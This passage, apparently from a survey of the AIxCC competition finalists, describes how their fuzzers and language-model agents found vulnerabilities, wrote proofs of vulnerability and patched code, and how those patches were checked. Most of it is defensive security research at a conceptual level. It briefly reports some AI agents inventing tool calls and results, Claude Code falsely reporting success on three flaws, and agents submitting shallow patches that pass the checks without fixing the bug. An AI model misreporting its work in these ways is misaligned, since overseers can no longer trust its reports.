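The two systems with directed fuzzing found no delta-scan vulnerability that every other system missed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the finalists' success on delta scans came mainly from language models, which could read the change and write an input for it. The result suggests that directed fuzzing was unnecessary for finding the flaws in this final, though two systems are a small sample. Directed fuzzing may still have helped by finding some of the same flaws sooner, since earlier submissions earned more points.

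### Which methods produced the PoVs

Atlantis has the most detailed published record of which method found which vulnerabilities. Kim and colleagues identified the part of the system that produced each of 118 PoVs that passed verification in the final.

| Part of Atlantis | Verified PoVs |
|---|---|
| Multilang: ordinary fuzzer | 58 |
| Multilang: seeds supplied with the challenge, unchanged | 9 |
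| Multilang: Testlang grammars | 8 |
| Multilang: language-model agents | 7 |
| Multilang: concolic execution | 2 |
| Multilang: model-written dictionaries | 0 |
| C subsystem, all methods | 18 |
| Java subsystem, all methods | 15 |
| Unknown, because of damaged logs | 1 |

The ordinary fuzzer produced about half of the PoVs, but the table lists each PoV only under the method that took the last step. If a model's script got past a checksum and the fuzzer then made the change that caused the crash, the PoV counts as the fuzzer's. The team observed that the other methods kept extending coverage in this way during the rehearsals and its own tests. The figures therefore can't show how many PoVs the fuzzer would have found by itself.

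The table also counts some flaws many times. The official results credit Atlantis with 43 vulnerabilities, far fewer than 118. A single libexif harness produced 18 of the PoVs, although the organisers had planted only two flaws in that project. It is more useful to compare the methods where the ordinary fuzzer failed. The logs record verified PoVs on 48 named harnesses. On at least four of these, the only successful method relied on a language model (Testlang on one, agents on three). Concolic execution in Multilang succeeded on two harnesses, but the ordinary fuzzer also succeeded on both.

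Buttercup and BugBuster can be compared as whole systems. Trail of Bits (2025) describes Buttercup as libFuzzer and Jazzer with test cases from language models, supported by code-search tools. Buttercup did not use pre-collected seeds, extra fuzzers, dictionaries or directed fuzzing, which are conventional aids that BugBuster did use. Buttercup's models wrote the starting seeds, tried to increase coverage when it stalled, and wrote PoVs directly. To find bugs, BugBuster used models only to write starting seeds and to help match its collected seeds to harnesses.

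BugBuster found 41 vulnerabilities, two fewer than Atlantis. Buttercup found 28, although it spent about 19 times as much as BugBuster on models. Buttercup gained few points after the third of the final's seven phases, probably because of a technical failure, so the comparison makes BugBuster look better than it should. BugBuster's result is still good evidence that well-run conventional fuzzing, with limited use of models, could find a large share of the vulnerabilities in this final.

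## Language-model agents that look for bugs and write inputs to trigger them

Besides fuzzing, a system can produce a PoV by starting from the code. It picks out a suspected bug, called a candidate, and a language model writes an input to trigger it. Zhang and colleagues found at least part of this method in every system except BugBuster. Lacrosse used only the first step, picking out candidates, and used them to write patches.

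| System | Sources of candidates | Filter | Models write PoVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Models, CodeQL, lists of dangerous functions | An agent's choice, plus a check that a harness can reach the code | Yes |
| Buttercup | None | None | Yes |
| RoboDuck | Models, Infer | Ranking by a model's confidence | Yes |
| FuzzingBrain | Models | A model's choice | Yes |
| Artiphishell | Models, CodeQL, Semgrep, an entropy measure | Weighted vote among the sources | Yes |
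| Lacrosse | Models | Weighted vote among models | No |

CodeQL, Semgrep and Infer are static analysers. CodeQL lets a user query code like a database, for example to find every copy whose length comes from the input. Semgrep searches for patterns in the code. Infer works out which values a variable can have and follows them from one function to the next. A cruder method is to list dangerous functions, such as those that run system commands, and treat every call to one as a possible bug.

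### Finding candidates

RoboDuck used Infer and language models. Infer raises an alert whenever it can't prove that an operation is safe. Theori found that about 99.9% of these alerts were false in RoboDuck's workflow. Infer also missed some real bugs because of errors in its own code, a few of which Theori fixed. Infer needs to follow a project's compilation closely. Theori left it out of the final system for Java.

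RoboDuck scanned the code with language models in two ways, using two models for each. One scan showed the model a single function with little context, which would be enough for the picture library, where the missing check and the copy are in the same function. The other scan put several related files into one prompt, so the model could notice, for instance, that a caller already limits the title's length. In both scans, the models answered in one step, because the repositories were too large for agents to explore in full. The scans found several bugs that the traditional tools had missed, but also raised many false alarms.

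A delta scan covers much less code, so RoboDuck could give the job to agents. One agent read the whole change, and another read only the parts that the compiler used. To reduce false alarms, Theori required the agent to state the conditions an input must meet to trigger each bug (*Building Effective LLM Agents*, 2025). Later agents could use this information, but Theori required it mainly to make the model consider whether a harness could trigger the bug at all. In one example, the agent reported exactly the three flaws contained in a change to the web server Nginx.

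Atlantis relied more on dangerous functions, especially for Java. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes Gondar, a system the team built for the competition to combine agents with the Jazzer fuzzer. Gondar uses CodeQL's list of dangerous functions but drops its assumptions about where an attacker's data enters the program, because here the data enters through the harness. Static analysis first removes some of the thousands of calls to these functions, as it did for the team's directed fuzzer. An agent then reads the source and discards a call if it finds concrete evidence that an attacker can't exploit it. A few hundred calls remain, including over 96% of the exploitable ones.

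### Filtering by probability or by vote

RoboDuck's first filter asked a model to label each candidate bug "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token, which some providers let the user see. These probabilities can be used to rank candidates that get the same label. For example, a candidate labeled "likely" with a probability of 0.97 would be examined before one labeled "likely" with a probability of 0.55. RoboDuck repeated the question several times, because the probabilities varied slightly between runs, and turned the results into a score from 0 to 1.

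RoboDuck's first filter scored each candidate bug report for about $0.001. The second, an agent that browsed the source code to check the report, cost about $0.50 per candidate. With 10,000 candidates, scoring them all would cost $10 and sending them all to the agent would cost $5,000. RoboDuck sent at most the top 20%, which would cost $1,000 in this example. Even that is more than the average model budget for one challenge in the final, so the system also had a spending cap for each task. A real bug that scored below the cut-off would never reach the agent.

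The agent also made the reports more useful. In a practice round, the organisers hid a backdoor in FreeRDP, an open-source program for controlling a computer remotely. They disguised the code heavily and expected systems to struggle with it. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) shows that a model easily recognised the backdoor as code that runs whatever the network sends. The first filter gave the report the maximum score. For about $0.80, the agent then traced the route from the harness to the backdoor and listed five conditions that an input had to meet, which the next agent could work from.

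Artiphishell and Lacrosse used weighted votes, in which each source that flagged a piece of code added to its score and more trusted sources added more. Artiphishell combined static analysers with models, while Lacrosse combined several models. A vote can correct one source's mistake if the others do not share it, whereas the reliability of RoboDuck's score depended on how well a model's confidence matched how often it was right. Zhang and colleagues did not test the techniques separately, so the results of the final can't show which filter worked better.

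### How RoboDuck writes a PoV

A candidate bug that passed both filters went to an agent whose only task was to write an input that triggered it. Theori gave this agent three kinds of help, based on what Theori's researchers would do.

The first was an input encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful values into the bytes a harness expects. For the picture library, the encoder might take a title and a declared length and return a complete file. An agent could then try a 65-byte title without working out the file's layout again. To test each encoder separately, RoboDuck passed in a known value, stopped the program in a debugger and checked that the value had arrived in the right variable. It then saved the encoder for every later attempt on the same harness.

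The second was another agent that answered questions about the source code. It had narrow tools for reading a definition, finding references to a name and viewing about 50 lines around a given line. Theori did not give it a general command line because a careless search can return too much text for a model to handle. Searching the Linux source for "main", for example, returns 9 MB. The main agent saw only its question and the answer, which kept the intermediate searches out of its limited memory.

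The third was a debugging agent, which ran a failed input and explained where it had gone wrong. If several attempts failed, the control code prompted the main agent to list three possible reasons and test each with the debugging agent. RoboDuck ran three copies of the main agent at once, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. When one succeeded, the system stopped the others. This cost more but saved time, which the scoring rewarded.

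Tyler Nighswander, who led the Theori team, told reporters that RoboDuck "would still function" without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. The published logs partly support this, since they show agents writing PoVs without any input from a fuzzer. But the agents still depended on compilers, debuggers, an index of the source code, harnesses and sanitizers. Nighswander's claim is plausible if "non-AI part" means the fuzzers and Infer. It still leaves open how many bugs the reduced system would find, and nobody ran that version in the final.

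### One flaw in FreeRDP, from alert to crash

One of Theori's logs concerns a flaw in FreeRDP that the organisers had not planted. FreeRDP's developers had already fixed it, but only after the organisers copied the code and after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned about the fix from that data.

The log begins with an alert from Infer, which counts against the claim that RoboDuck did not need its non-AI part. The alert was about a function that reads information about a user's monitors, where subtracting one number from another might give a result too large for 32 bits. Infer could not determine any limits on either number.

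The agent first requested more detail about the bug, then a harness that could reach the function. The input encoder left most of the message for the agent to build. The agent looked for existing test files to adapt, found none, and decided to try a minimal message first. The helper ran out of steps before answering some of the agent's questions about the source, so the agent sent simpler questions.

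The message did not reach the function. The debugging agent found that FreeRDP had rejected it at an earlier check because a standard identifier was missing, and explained where to add it. The agents could not look up the protocol online, but the model already contained enough information about it for them to continue. After 40 minutes and about $4.25 in model costs, the main agent had an input that crashed the program.

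Theori had run libFuzzer on FreeRDP for many hours on many cores, with seeds from OSS-Fuzz, and never found this flaw. The team saw activity in that part of the code only when a model had written the input. However, RoboDuck identified the bug in several test runs but rarely triggered it. The $4.25 covers only one successful attempt. Theori's agents spent hundreds of dollars per project on PoVs, including attempts on false alarms and on code that the build may have made unreachable.

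An agent can be more flexible than a fixed procedure, as another log shows. A candidate bug in the text extractor Apache Tika called for a zip file that would make the program use a path outside the intended folder. The agent's attempts failed because Tika handled zip files safely. The agent then noticed that Tika used a different code path for tar archives, switched to another harness and succeeded with its first tar file.

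### FuzzingBrain and Buttercup

FuzzingBrain used much simpler procedures and ran many of them at once. Of its 23 strategies, 10 wrote PoVs and 13 wrote patches. According to Sheng and colleagues, the simplest PoV strategy for delta scans gave a model the code change, the harness and some advice about the sanitizer. The model replied with a Python script that created one input file. A control program ran the script and passed the file to the harness. If nothing crashed, the program gave the model the output and a summary of the code that the input had executed. Each of the five models had up to five attempts before the next took over, within a total limit of 30 minutes.

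FuzzingBrain's control program, not its models, determined each next step, so the models had far less control over the process than RoboDuck's. Zhang and colleagues still count FuzzingBrain among the systems with PoV-writing agents.

In a more advanced strategy, the system asked the model for five input files per attempt and added the full source of every changed function to the prompt. It could also use call paths, which list the functions a program must pass through to get from the harness to the suspect code. The system prompted the model separately for each of up to 20 paths. For full scans, static analysis first listed the functions each harness could reach, and models then ranked them by how likely they were to contain a flaw.

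FuzzingBrain also gave its models a separate prompt for each class of weakness, covering 10 classes for C and 15 for Java from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of flaw. In the picture library, a prompt about buffer overflows would direct the model towards titles longer than 64 bytes, while a prompt about division by zero would waste a model call. Atlantis, Buttercup and Artiphishell gave their agents similar guidance, but RoboDuck did not.

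In the three practice rounds, FuzzingBrain's models produced nearly all its PoVs, mostly within 30 minutes, and libFuzzer contributed only one or two. Fuzzing might have found the rest too, since the team used only libFuzzer in a minimal setup. The team later concluded that other fuzzers would probably have added more PoVs.

The approach also wasted money. In one practice round, the system used up its OpenAI credits, largely on harnesses that could not reach the vulnerable code. For the final, the team limited the models to 60 minutes on each harness and sanitizer, or 45 if the system already had a PoV for the project. The team also switched off the sanitizer that detects integer overflows, so FuzzingBrain could not have proved a flaw like the one in FreeRDP.

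Buttercup skipped the candidate step. Its agent received source code and guidance for each weakness class, identified where a bug might be, and wrote scripts to trigger it. This avoided sorting through thousands of alerts, but it left Buttercup without a list of suspected bugs for other tasks. RoboDuck, by contrast, sent its filtered candidates to its patch writer and PoV writer at the same time, and checked incoming SARIF reports against its list.

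### Reaching the code and triggering the fault

Atlantis and Artiphishell split PoV writing between one agent that reaches the suspect code and another that triggers the fault there. Zhang and colleagues classify RoboDuck the same way, although Theori describes it as one main agent with helpers.

Team Atlanta's *Atlantis-Java* explains the reason for the split with a backdoor that the organisers planted in Jenkins for the semifinal. The backdoor could run a system command, but only if a web request had a special header whose value matched the SHA-256 hash of a fixed phrase. A fuzzer can't realistically guess the hash, but a script can calculate it. To trigger the fault, the request also had to make Jenkins run the command that Jazzer detects. Coverage gives a fuzzer little help with this, because an input that runs the wrong command may execute the same code as one that runs the right command.

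Jazzer requires exact class names as well as exact commands. In another case from Team Atlanta, a program loads whatever Java class the input names, so an attacker can choose which code it loads. Jazzer reports this flaw only if the class is called `jaz.Zer`, so an input that names `jaz.Zero` or `jaz.zer` earns no points.

A model can easily make a mistake this small and still report success. Theori found that small models sometimes invented entire tool calls, including the results. The systems therefore ran each input through the harness instead of relying on the model's account. When an agent triggered the FreeRDP backdoor, the harness produced too much output for the control code to pass on, so the agent received only an error message. The control code had still detected the crash, so it saved the input and ended the attempt.

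### The exchange between agents and fuzzers

The five systems whose models wrote PoVs passed even unsuccessful inputs to their fuzzers, because an input that fails can still be a good seed. For example, an input that names `jaz.Zero` fails, but a fuzzer only has to delete one letter to correct it. FuzzingBrain passed these inputs through a shared folder. Its models produced so many files that the system deleted any input after ten minutes, on the assumption that newer ones were more relevant.

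In Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell, the fuzzers also gave the agents coverage data and inputs that had reached the suspect code without triggering the fault. In the Java part of Atlantis, when any fuzzer found an input that reached a dangerous call, the system saved it with a record of the function calls that led there. A model could then start from that input and work only on triggering the fault.

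Team Atlanta describe how this worked for a "zip slip" flaw in Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. In a zip slip, a file name inside an archive causes the program to write outside the intended folder. An agent identified the pattern and built archives with nearly the right structure, but none triggered the sanitizer. The system added these archives to the corpus of the fuzzer, Jazzer, which mutated them until one did.

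After the competition, the team compared Jazzer alone with Gondar, which combines Jazzer with the agents, on 54 Java flaws from 22 projects. Jazzer alone triggered eight flaws with 3 cores and 12 hours per target, and still only eight with 50 cores and 24 hours. In the larger run, it never reached the vulnerable call for 46% of the flaws, and reached the call without triggering the fault for another 39%. Gondar triggered 41 with its best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the much cheaper GPT-5-nano, it triggered 27 for a total of $182, compared with $3,264 for the larger Jazzer run.

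The team then removed one agent at a time from a version of Gondar that triggered 37 flaws. Without the agent that reaches the code, Gondar reached 29 flaws instead of 42. Without the agent that triggers the fault, it triggered 18 instead of 37.

Seven of the 54 flaws needed the exchange, since neither the agents nor Jazzer found them alone. But most of Gondar's advantage over Jazzer came from flaws that did not depend on the exchange. The result comes from Gondar's own developers, who assembled the benchmark, took 20 of its flaws from AIxCC and planted another 15 themselves. The benchmark covers only Java, where the input often needs a precise structure and ordinary fuzzing is at its weakest.

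## How the systems write patches

A PoV shows where the program crashes, but the code that needs changing may be somewhere else. All seven finalists used much the same loop to get from a crash to a repair. A language model works out the cause and writes a patch, and the system tests it. If a test fails, the model gets the error output and tries again.

| Step | What it receives | What it returns |
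|---|---|---|
| Root-cause analysis | The source code, the crash report, one or more PoVs and, in a delta scan, the code change | An explanation of the faulty logic and where to fix it |
| Generation | That explanation, the relevant code and any failed patches | New code, turned into a diff (a list of lines to remove and add) |
| Validation | The diff, the PoVs and the project's own tests | A pass, or a compiler error, crash report or failed test |
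| Retry | The failed patch and the error output | A revised explanation or patch |

Kim and colleagues report that a repair in Atlantis began with a request containing the crashing input and the names of the project, harness and sanitizer. This was enough to reproduce the crash.

### Finding the cause

In the original picture library, the crash and the missing check are in the same function. Suppose instead that `read_title` stores a title of any length in a record, and a second function, `draw_caption`, later copies it into a 64-byte buffer. The stack trace in the crash report lists the functions still running at the time of the crash, so it includes `draw_caption` but not `read_title`, which has already finished. A model given only the trace will probably shorten the copy in `draw_caption`, but any other function that copies the title will still overrun its buffer.

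According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), repair agents generally tend to make shallow edits that only stop the crash unless they have strong evidence of where the bug starts. The paper's agent, Kumushi, ranks parts of the code by evidence collected while the program runs. In automatic tests on 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities, Kumushi did much better than earlier specialised agents and about as well as a leading commercial coding agent. Experts who read the patches found that more of Kumushi's fixed the root cause.

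Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell made root-cause analysis a separate step, while the other three left it to the model that wrote the patch. Several PoVs for one flaw can help, because what they have in common narrows down the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that Buttercup used up to 15 PoVs per sanitizer and RoboDuck up to three. Artiphishell also had a method that didn't use a language model, which combined stack traces, static-analysis alerts and patterns from fuzzing in a weighted vote on the flaw's likely location.

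### Writing and testing the change

A model that writes the diff itself has to get the line numbers and surrounding text exactly right. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that patches are better when the model writes the new code and a program calculates the diff. RoboDuck recorded each edit in a virtual copy of the files, so it could undo a bad edit without losing the others.

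The systems validate a patch by compiling the patched program, rerunning the PoV and running the project's tests, although BugBuster skipped the tests. Validation can take longer than writing the patch. Team Atlanta needed over ten minutes to validate a patch for Nginx, which limited the number of agents it could use. Atlantis and Artiphishell saved time by reusing parts of earlier builds. In Team Atlanta's measurements, this cut build times by 55% for C projects and 66% for Java projects.

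Atlantis missed at least one patch because builds were slow. It allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and compiling Wireshark took most of that time. When Zhang and colleagues later ran one of its agents separately, the agent patched the same flaw.

### How the teams divided the work

Team Atlanta first tried to build a single agent that could patch every kind of flaw. The team's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* explains that this agent became complex and brittle, and that improving it for one kind of flaw often didn't help with others. The final system had eight agents. Six were the team's own, and the other two were the open-source coding agents Aider and SWE-agent. Two of the eight each ran with two different models, making ten instances.

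One agent, MultiRetrieval, kept fetching more code as it revised a patch. Another, Vincent, first listed the properties of the program that its patch had to preserve. Atlantis tested the agents' patches and accepted the first one that passed. The team couldn't choose by majority vote, because two correct patches may look quite different.

Accepting the first successful patch favours fast agents, and the Atlantis team had noticed that some of these deleted a function or made it return early instead of fixing it. Atlantis therefore ran four groups of agents in parallel, with one agent at a time in each, and generally put the more reliable agents first. Agents that used the same model provider shared a group so that they would not all hit its usage limit at once. Using different agents also helped when one failed. In the final, an agent called Martian failed because one of its code-search tools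 did not start, but other agents still produced patches.

Buttercup used a chain of four agents. The first looked for the cause of the bug, the second described a repair strategy in words and the third wrote the code. The fourth, the reflection agent, analysed failures at any step and advised the others on what to change.

RoboDuck's main patching agent had more freedom. It wrote and tested patches in a loop and sent questions about the code to a second agent, as RoboDuck's PoV writer did.

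BugBuster had a single agent but ran it in 16 configurations. These combined different temperatures (a setting for how random a model's choices are) with different material in the prompt, such as stack traces or earlier failed patches. Like Atlantis, BugBuster relied on variety, but it needed far less engineering. Trail of Bits also credits it with "super patches" that fix two or more bugs at once. The final is a poor test of the design, because BugBuster lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission code.

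Lacrosse tried cheaper models first and moved to more expensive ones when those failed. There was some reason to expect this to work, since Team Atlanta found that small models such as GPT-4o-mini often did better than larger ones on its patching tasks. Team Atlanta guessed that the larger models overthought simple fixes. But Lacrosse broke down too early in the final to show whether this approach saved money.

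The remaining two systems also relied on a variety of patchers. Artiphishell ran an agent with wide freedom alongside a simpler patcher that gave a model the results of program analysis in a single call. FuzzingBrain's patching scripts differed mainly in how much code and specialist advice they put into the prompt.

### Giving the model the right code

A large project doesn't fit into a model's prompt, so every system had to choose what to include. Team Atlanta's *Teaching LLMs to Retrieve* uses a flaw in Nginx from the semifinal to show how much this choice can matter. The place to fix was obvious, but the surrounding code used two types whose definitions were in other files. Without those definitions, a model has to guess details such as which fields a record contains.

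The team ran Aider 20 times without the two short definitions, and five of the patches compiled. With the definitions, 18 of 20 compiled. The team checked only whether the patches compiled, so the results don't show how many fixed the flaw.

Every finalist let its models search the code, and five also prepared an index of functions and other names. Only Atlantis used a specially trained model in the final, a version of Meta's small open-weight model Llama-3.2-3B that chose code for a larger model to read. The small model read the crash report and named functions or types to retrieve, and an ordinary program fetched them. After four rounds of this, a commercial model received the collected code and wrote the patch.

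Team Atlanta trained the small model by reinforcement learning on seven vulnerabilities. The model made 12 attempts at a time, and training reinforced what the better attempts had done. An attempt earned a reward if its requests were in the right format and the resulting patch compiled, fixed the vulnerability and kept the program working.

One of the team's internal test cases shows why the choice of code affects more than compilation. A simplified version of Nginx records which optional features a request uses, with one bit per feature. The record has two 64-bit numbers, so it holds 128 bits, or 16 bytes. The faulty check multiplied the 16 bytes by 64 and so accepted any feature number below

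16 × 64 = 1,024.

A model given only the record's definition might lower the limit to 128, which would stop the crash. But a constant in another file gives the number of valid features as 64, so the program would still accept 64 invalid feature numbers. The trained model requested both the record's definition and the constant, and the commercial model then wrote the correct check. Without the constant, the patches consistently failed.

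The team tested three versions of the trained model on 18 vulnerabilities and got sound patches for 9, 11 and 10 of them. The team reports no comparable figure for the untrained model, so the benefit of the training is unclear. Training on later flaws also tended to erase what the model had learned from earlier ones. In the final, the agent that used the model repaired a buffer overflow in Wireshark, where the code had assumed a fixed buffer size instead of using the real one.

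### PatchIsland and Prism

In *PATCHISLAND*, Kim and colleagues tested Atlantis's patching method on 92 vulnerabilities that the organisers released after the competition. Each system received the organisers' PoVs, so it didn't have to find the flaws. PatchIsland used OpenAI's o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and repaired 84 of 92. A repair counted if it stopped the PoV and passed the project's tests, but it could still be wrong.

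The baselines were the patching components of Buttercup, with 57 repairs, and RoboDuck, with 16. (These numbers are from the results table; the text swaps the two systems in places.) RoboDuck's result looks too low, because it had about 20 correct patches in the final, where it also had to find the flaws itself. The researchers had separated both components from the systems they were built for, and they acknowledge that this may have changed how the components worked. Errors such as failed builds stopped 22% of one baseline's attempts and 9% of the other's, but none of PatchIsland's.

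The researchers also tested how much PatchIsland gained from having several agents. They ran each of five agents up to five times per flaw and counted a flaw as repaired if any run succeeded. Prism and MultiRetrieval each repaired 84 flaws, Vincent 83, Martian 76 and ClaudeLike 72. Together, the five repaired 87. Repeating one good agent was therefore almost as effective as combining all five, at least under test conditions. In PatchIsland itself, the agent with the highest priority produced 91% of the successful repairs. The stronger reason to have several agents is that others can take over when one breaks down.

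PatchIsland cost more to run than either baseline, though the paper plots the costs without giving totals. It held up fairly well in the final, where it correctly patched 27 (82%) of the 33 organiser-planted flaws that Atlantis triggered. The official total, which includes other flaws, was 31 patches for 43 vulnerabilities, the most of any team.

A later paper describes Prism, one of the five agents. Prism divides the work among three teams of agents: one explores the code and proposes a strategy, one writes the patch and one tests it. Each team receives only the information it needs, so that long search results don't distract the model. According to *Prism* (2026), the system repaired 77 of the same 92 vulnerabilities, a share 27 to 70 percentage points higher than the baselines achieved. PatchIsland's higher figure of 84 for the same agent may be due to the repeated runs.

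For 21 of the 92 flaws, as in the `draw_caption` example, the code that needed fixing did not appear in the stack trace. Prism repaired 13 of these (62%), compared with 64 of the other 71 (90%). The best baseline repaired about eight of the 21 and the worst none. The paper's abstract doesn't identify the baselines or give models or costs, so it is hard to judge how strong the baselines were. But the gap between Prism's two success rates is good evidence that finding the right place to fix is a large part of the difficulty.

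### Four architectures on the same flaws

The finalists' scores can't show which patching design was best. Xu and colleagues, from the university behind FuzzingBrain, ran a more controlled comparison on 19 Java vulnerabilities from delta scans. They tested three architectures designed for patching, each with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models came out after the final but before the organisers published the challenge data.

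In the fixed workflow, a program selected the suspicious functions, put them into a prompt and tested the model's answer, always in the same order. The single agent chose when to search, edit and test. The multi-agent system, much like Buttercup, had specialist agents for finding code, explaining the cause, planning, writing, testing and reflecting on failures. The fourth architecture was Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, which can write scripts to search the code.

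| Architecture | Model | Repaired, out of 19 | Median tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | GPT-5 | 12 | 8,000 |
| Fixed workflow | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 37,000 |
| Single agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 10,000 |
| Single agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 95,000 |
| Multi-agent | GPT-5 | 13 | 92,000 |
| Multi-agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 111,000 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 179,000 |

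A repair had to stop the proof of vulnerability (PoV) and pass the tests. The medians come from the paper's figures for individual flaws and exclude flaws that fewer than two setups repaired. The paper reports tokens and time but no dollar costs.

Claude Code repaired the most flaws, although it had none of the special patching tools. It took 3 to 12 minutes per repair, while one fixed-workflow repair took 81 minutes. It reported success on all 19 flaws, but the researchers found that three of these reports were false.

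One of the three was a flaw in ZooKeeper code that counts the colons in a server address. The program restarted each search from the beginning, so it kept finding the same colon and looped forever. Claude Code stopped before testing its patch against all the PoVs. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 fixed the flaw by starting each search just after the previous colon, but this took 60 agent calls and about 586,000 tokens. The fixed workflow with GPT-5 also repaired it, using fewer than 3,000 tokens.

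Xu and colleagues conclude that architecture and the number of iterations matter more than the model's ability alone, but their results support this only weakly. Changing the model in the multi-agent system changed the number of repairs by five, whereas Claude Code beat the single agent on the same model by three. With only 19 flaws, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The results suggest that dividing the work among more agents does not guarantee better patches, since the multi-agent system did worst of all with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

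### Patches without a PoV

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also tried to patch flaws they had not triggered. In the compressed picture format, for example, a model could detect the missing length check and add it without building a file that passes both checksums. The final's rules encouraged this because a patch no longer needed a PoV from the same system.

For these patches, the systems started from a suspected bug or a code change. They could check that the patched program compiled and passed its tests, but a program can pass both checks even if the suspected bug doesn't exist. All three teams therefore limited the number of these patches and submitted them late. RoboDuck also submitted them only if its PoV-based patches had a record of success, while FuzzingBrain fuzzed the patched program for 25 seconds and had a model judge whether the fix was real. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain still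 had low patch accuracy overall, though Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges.

Systems could also accidentally fix flaws they had not triggered. The organisers had planted five similar flaws in one function of shadowsocks-libev, a program for getting around internet censorship. The function reads JSON, a common text format for data, and some of the flaws concerned the words `true`, `false` and `null`. When the function reached a "t", it checked that at least three characters were left, including the "t", and then read four. A file that ended in "tru" therefore made it read one byte too far. Atlantis had a PoV for the mistake in `true`, and its patch also corrected the same mistake in `false` and `null`.

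Three systems patched shadowsocks flaws for which they had no PoV, although two of them normally required one before writing a patch. They had recognised a pattern and corrected it throughout the function, as a careful programmer would. A crash had already confirmed that the pattern was dangerous, so they were not patching on suspicion alone.

Some evidence suggests that patches written without a PoV can work on real flaws too. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 11 patches, all in Java, for flaws that the organisers had not planted. The systems wrote three of these patches without a PoV.

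## How patches are checked and why some that pass are wrong

A patch has to remove the flaw and leave the rest of the program working. The finalists' systems had six ways between them to check this before submitting a patch, but only Artiphishell routinely used all six. To see what each check can catch in the picture library, suppose a system has a PoV with a 200-byte title and the project's only test reads the "cat" file.

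| Check | A bad patch it catches | A bad patch it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Calls a function that doesn't exist | Anything that compiles |
| Replay of the PoV | Rejects titles over 220 bytes | Rejects only titles of exactly 200 bytes |
| The project's own tests | Rejects every file | Rejects titles over 32 bytes |
| Replay of other PoVs, such as one with a 100-byte title | Rejects only titles of exactly 200 bytes | Rejects titles over 80 bytes |
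| A short fuzzing run on the patched program | Rejects titles over 80 bytes | Rejects titles over 32 bytes |
| Review by a language model | Rejects titles over 32 bytes, if the model notices that the buffer holds 64 | Any mistake the model fails to recognise |

Replaying every PoV takes time, so some systems replayed fewer while revising a patch. Zhang and colleagues found that Atlantis and FuzzingBrain started with one. Before submission, Atlantis replayed all the PoVs it had and FuzzingBrain replayed at most five. Lacrosse used a single PoV throughout. A system could replay only the PoVs it had found itself, so replaying them was a weak check for any flaw it had triggered in only one way.

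Artiphishell fuzzed the patched program for five minutes, which could reveal ways to trigger the bug that its proofs of vulnerability didn't cover. But a fuzzer reports only crashes and hangs, and a patch that makes the program reject valid images causes neither. A language model reviewing the patch can flag this kind of error even if no test covers the change. In Atlantis, the model checked whether a patch addressed the root cause and followed the planned repair. Artiphishell's model checked whether a patch was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects.

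Sometimes the right behaviour is a matter of choice. The picture format allows titles of up to 255 bytes, so a patch that rejects titles over 64 bytes stops the overrun but also rejects files that the format permits. The developers might prefer a larger buffer.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, looked for evidence of such preferences in the tests that developers add when they fix a flaw. They ran three repair systems on 209 flaws from 20 projects. More than 40% of the patches that stopped the PoV and passed the existing tests failed the developers' new ones. In one case, PHP's `range` function crashed when it was called to count down from the number 9.9 to the text "0". The developers' fix made it return ten numbers, while the automatic patch made it raise an error. The automatic patch closed the security hole, so the 40% includes patches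 that are safe but not what the developers wanted. As *DeepDiff* (2026) points out, a system repairing a new flaw has no developers' fix to compare its patch with.

### Two simpler agents on the planted flaws

Zhang and colleagues measured how many passing patches for the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities were wrong, in an experiment that also tested fuzzing alone. They gave two agents, MultiRetrieval (a fairly minimal agent taken from Atlantis) and Claude Code, the true PoVs for all 63, so neither had to find the vulnerabilities. Both agents used a model available during the competition. The researchers ran each agent three times, combined the results and reviewed the patches by hand. At least two security experts checked the verdicts.

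| | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed every automatic check | 57 | 53 |
| Correct after manual review | 31 | 33 |
| Wrong, as a share of those that passed | 45.6% | 37.7% |

These results cast doubt on repair rates based only on automatic checks. In the *PATCHISLAND* tests, MultiRetrieval repaired 84 of 92 flaws (91%), as judged by such checks. Here its patches passed the automatic checks for 90% of the flaws, but only 49% of the flaws had a correct patch. The figures for Prism and the four architectures that Xu and colleagues compared may be too high for the same reason.

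Together, the two agents correctly repaired 36 flaws. Most were standard bugs, such as a missing length check, a missing null check or an insecure setting in an XML parser, and the crash report showed the cause directly. Some were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", which an agent only had to delete.

### Five kinds of error

Some patches only suppressed the symptom. Several planted flaws made a program loop forever, and to stop this the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The program no longer hung, so the proof of vulnerability (PoV) stopped working, but the mistake that caused the endless loop was still there.

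Other patches were incomplete. In systemd and libexif, a faulty memory-handling function left a pointer to memory that the program had already released. The agents cleared the pointer in the code that called the function, but not in the function itself, so the bug remained for other callers.

A patch can also change what the program does. One patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along edges. The patch changed a conversion that calculates a pixel's colour partly from neighbouring pixels, and it handled those neighbours incorrectly. The functional tests did not cover this.

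Some patches introduced new bugs. In shadowsocks, an agent added an extra `break`, a command that leaves a loop or block early, so part of the encoding code could never run.

Some repairs required domain knowledge. A network packet includes a value for its own length, but the sender can set it to any number. Some Wireshark patches relied on this value instead of the length the program had verified.

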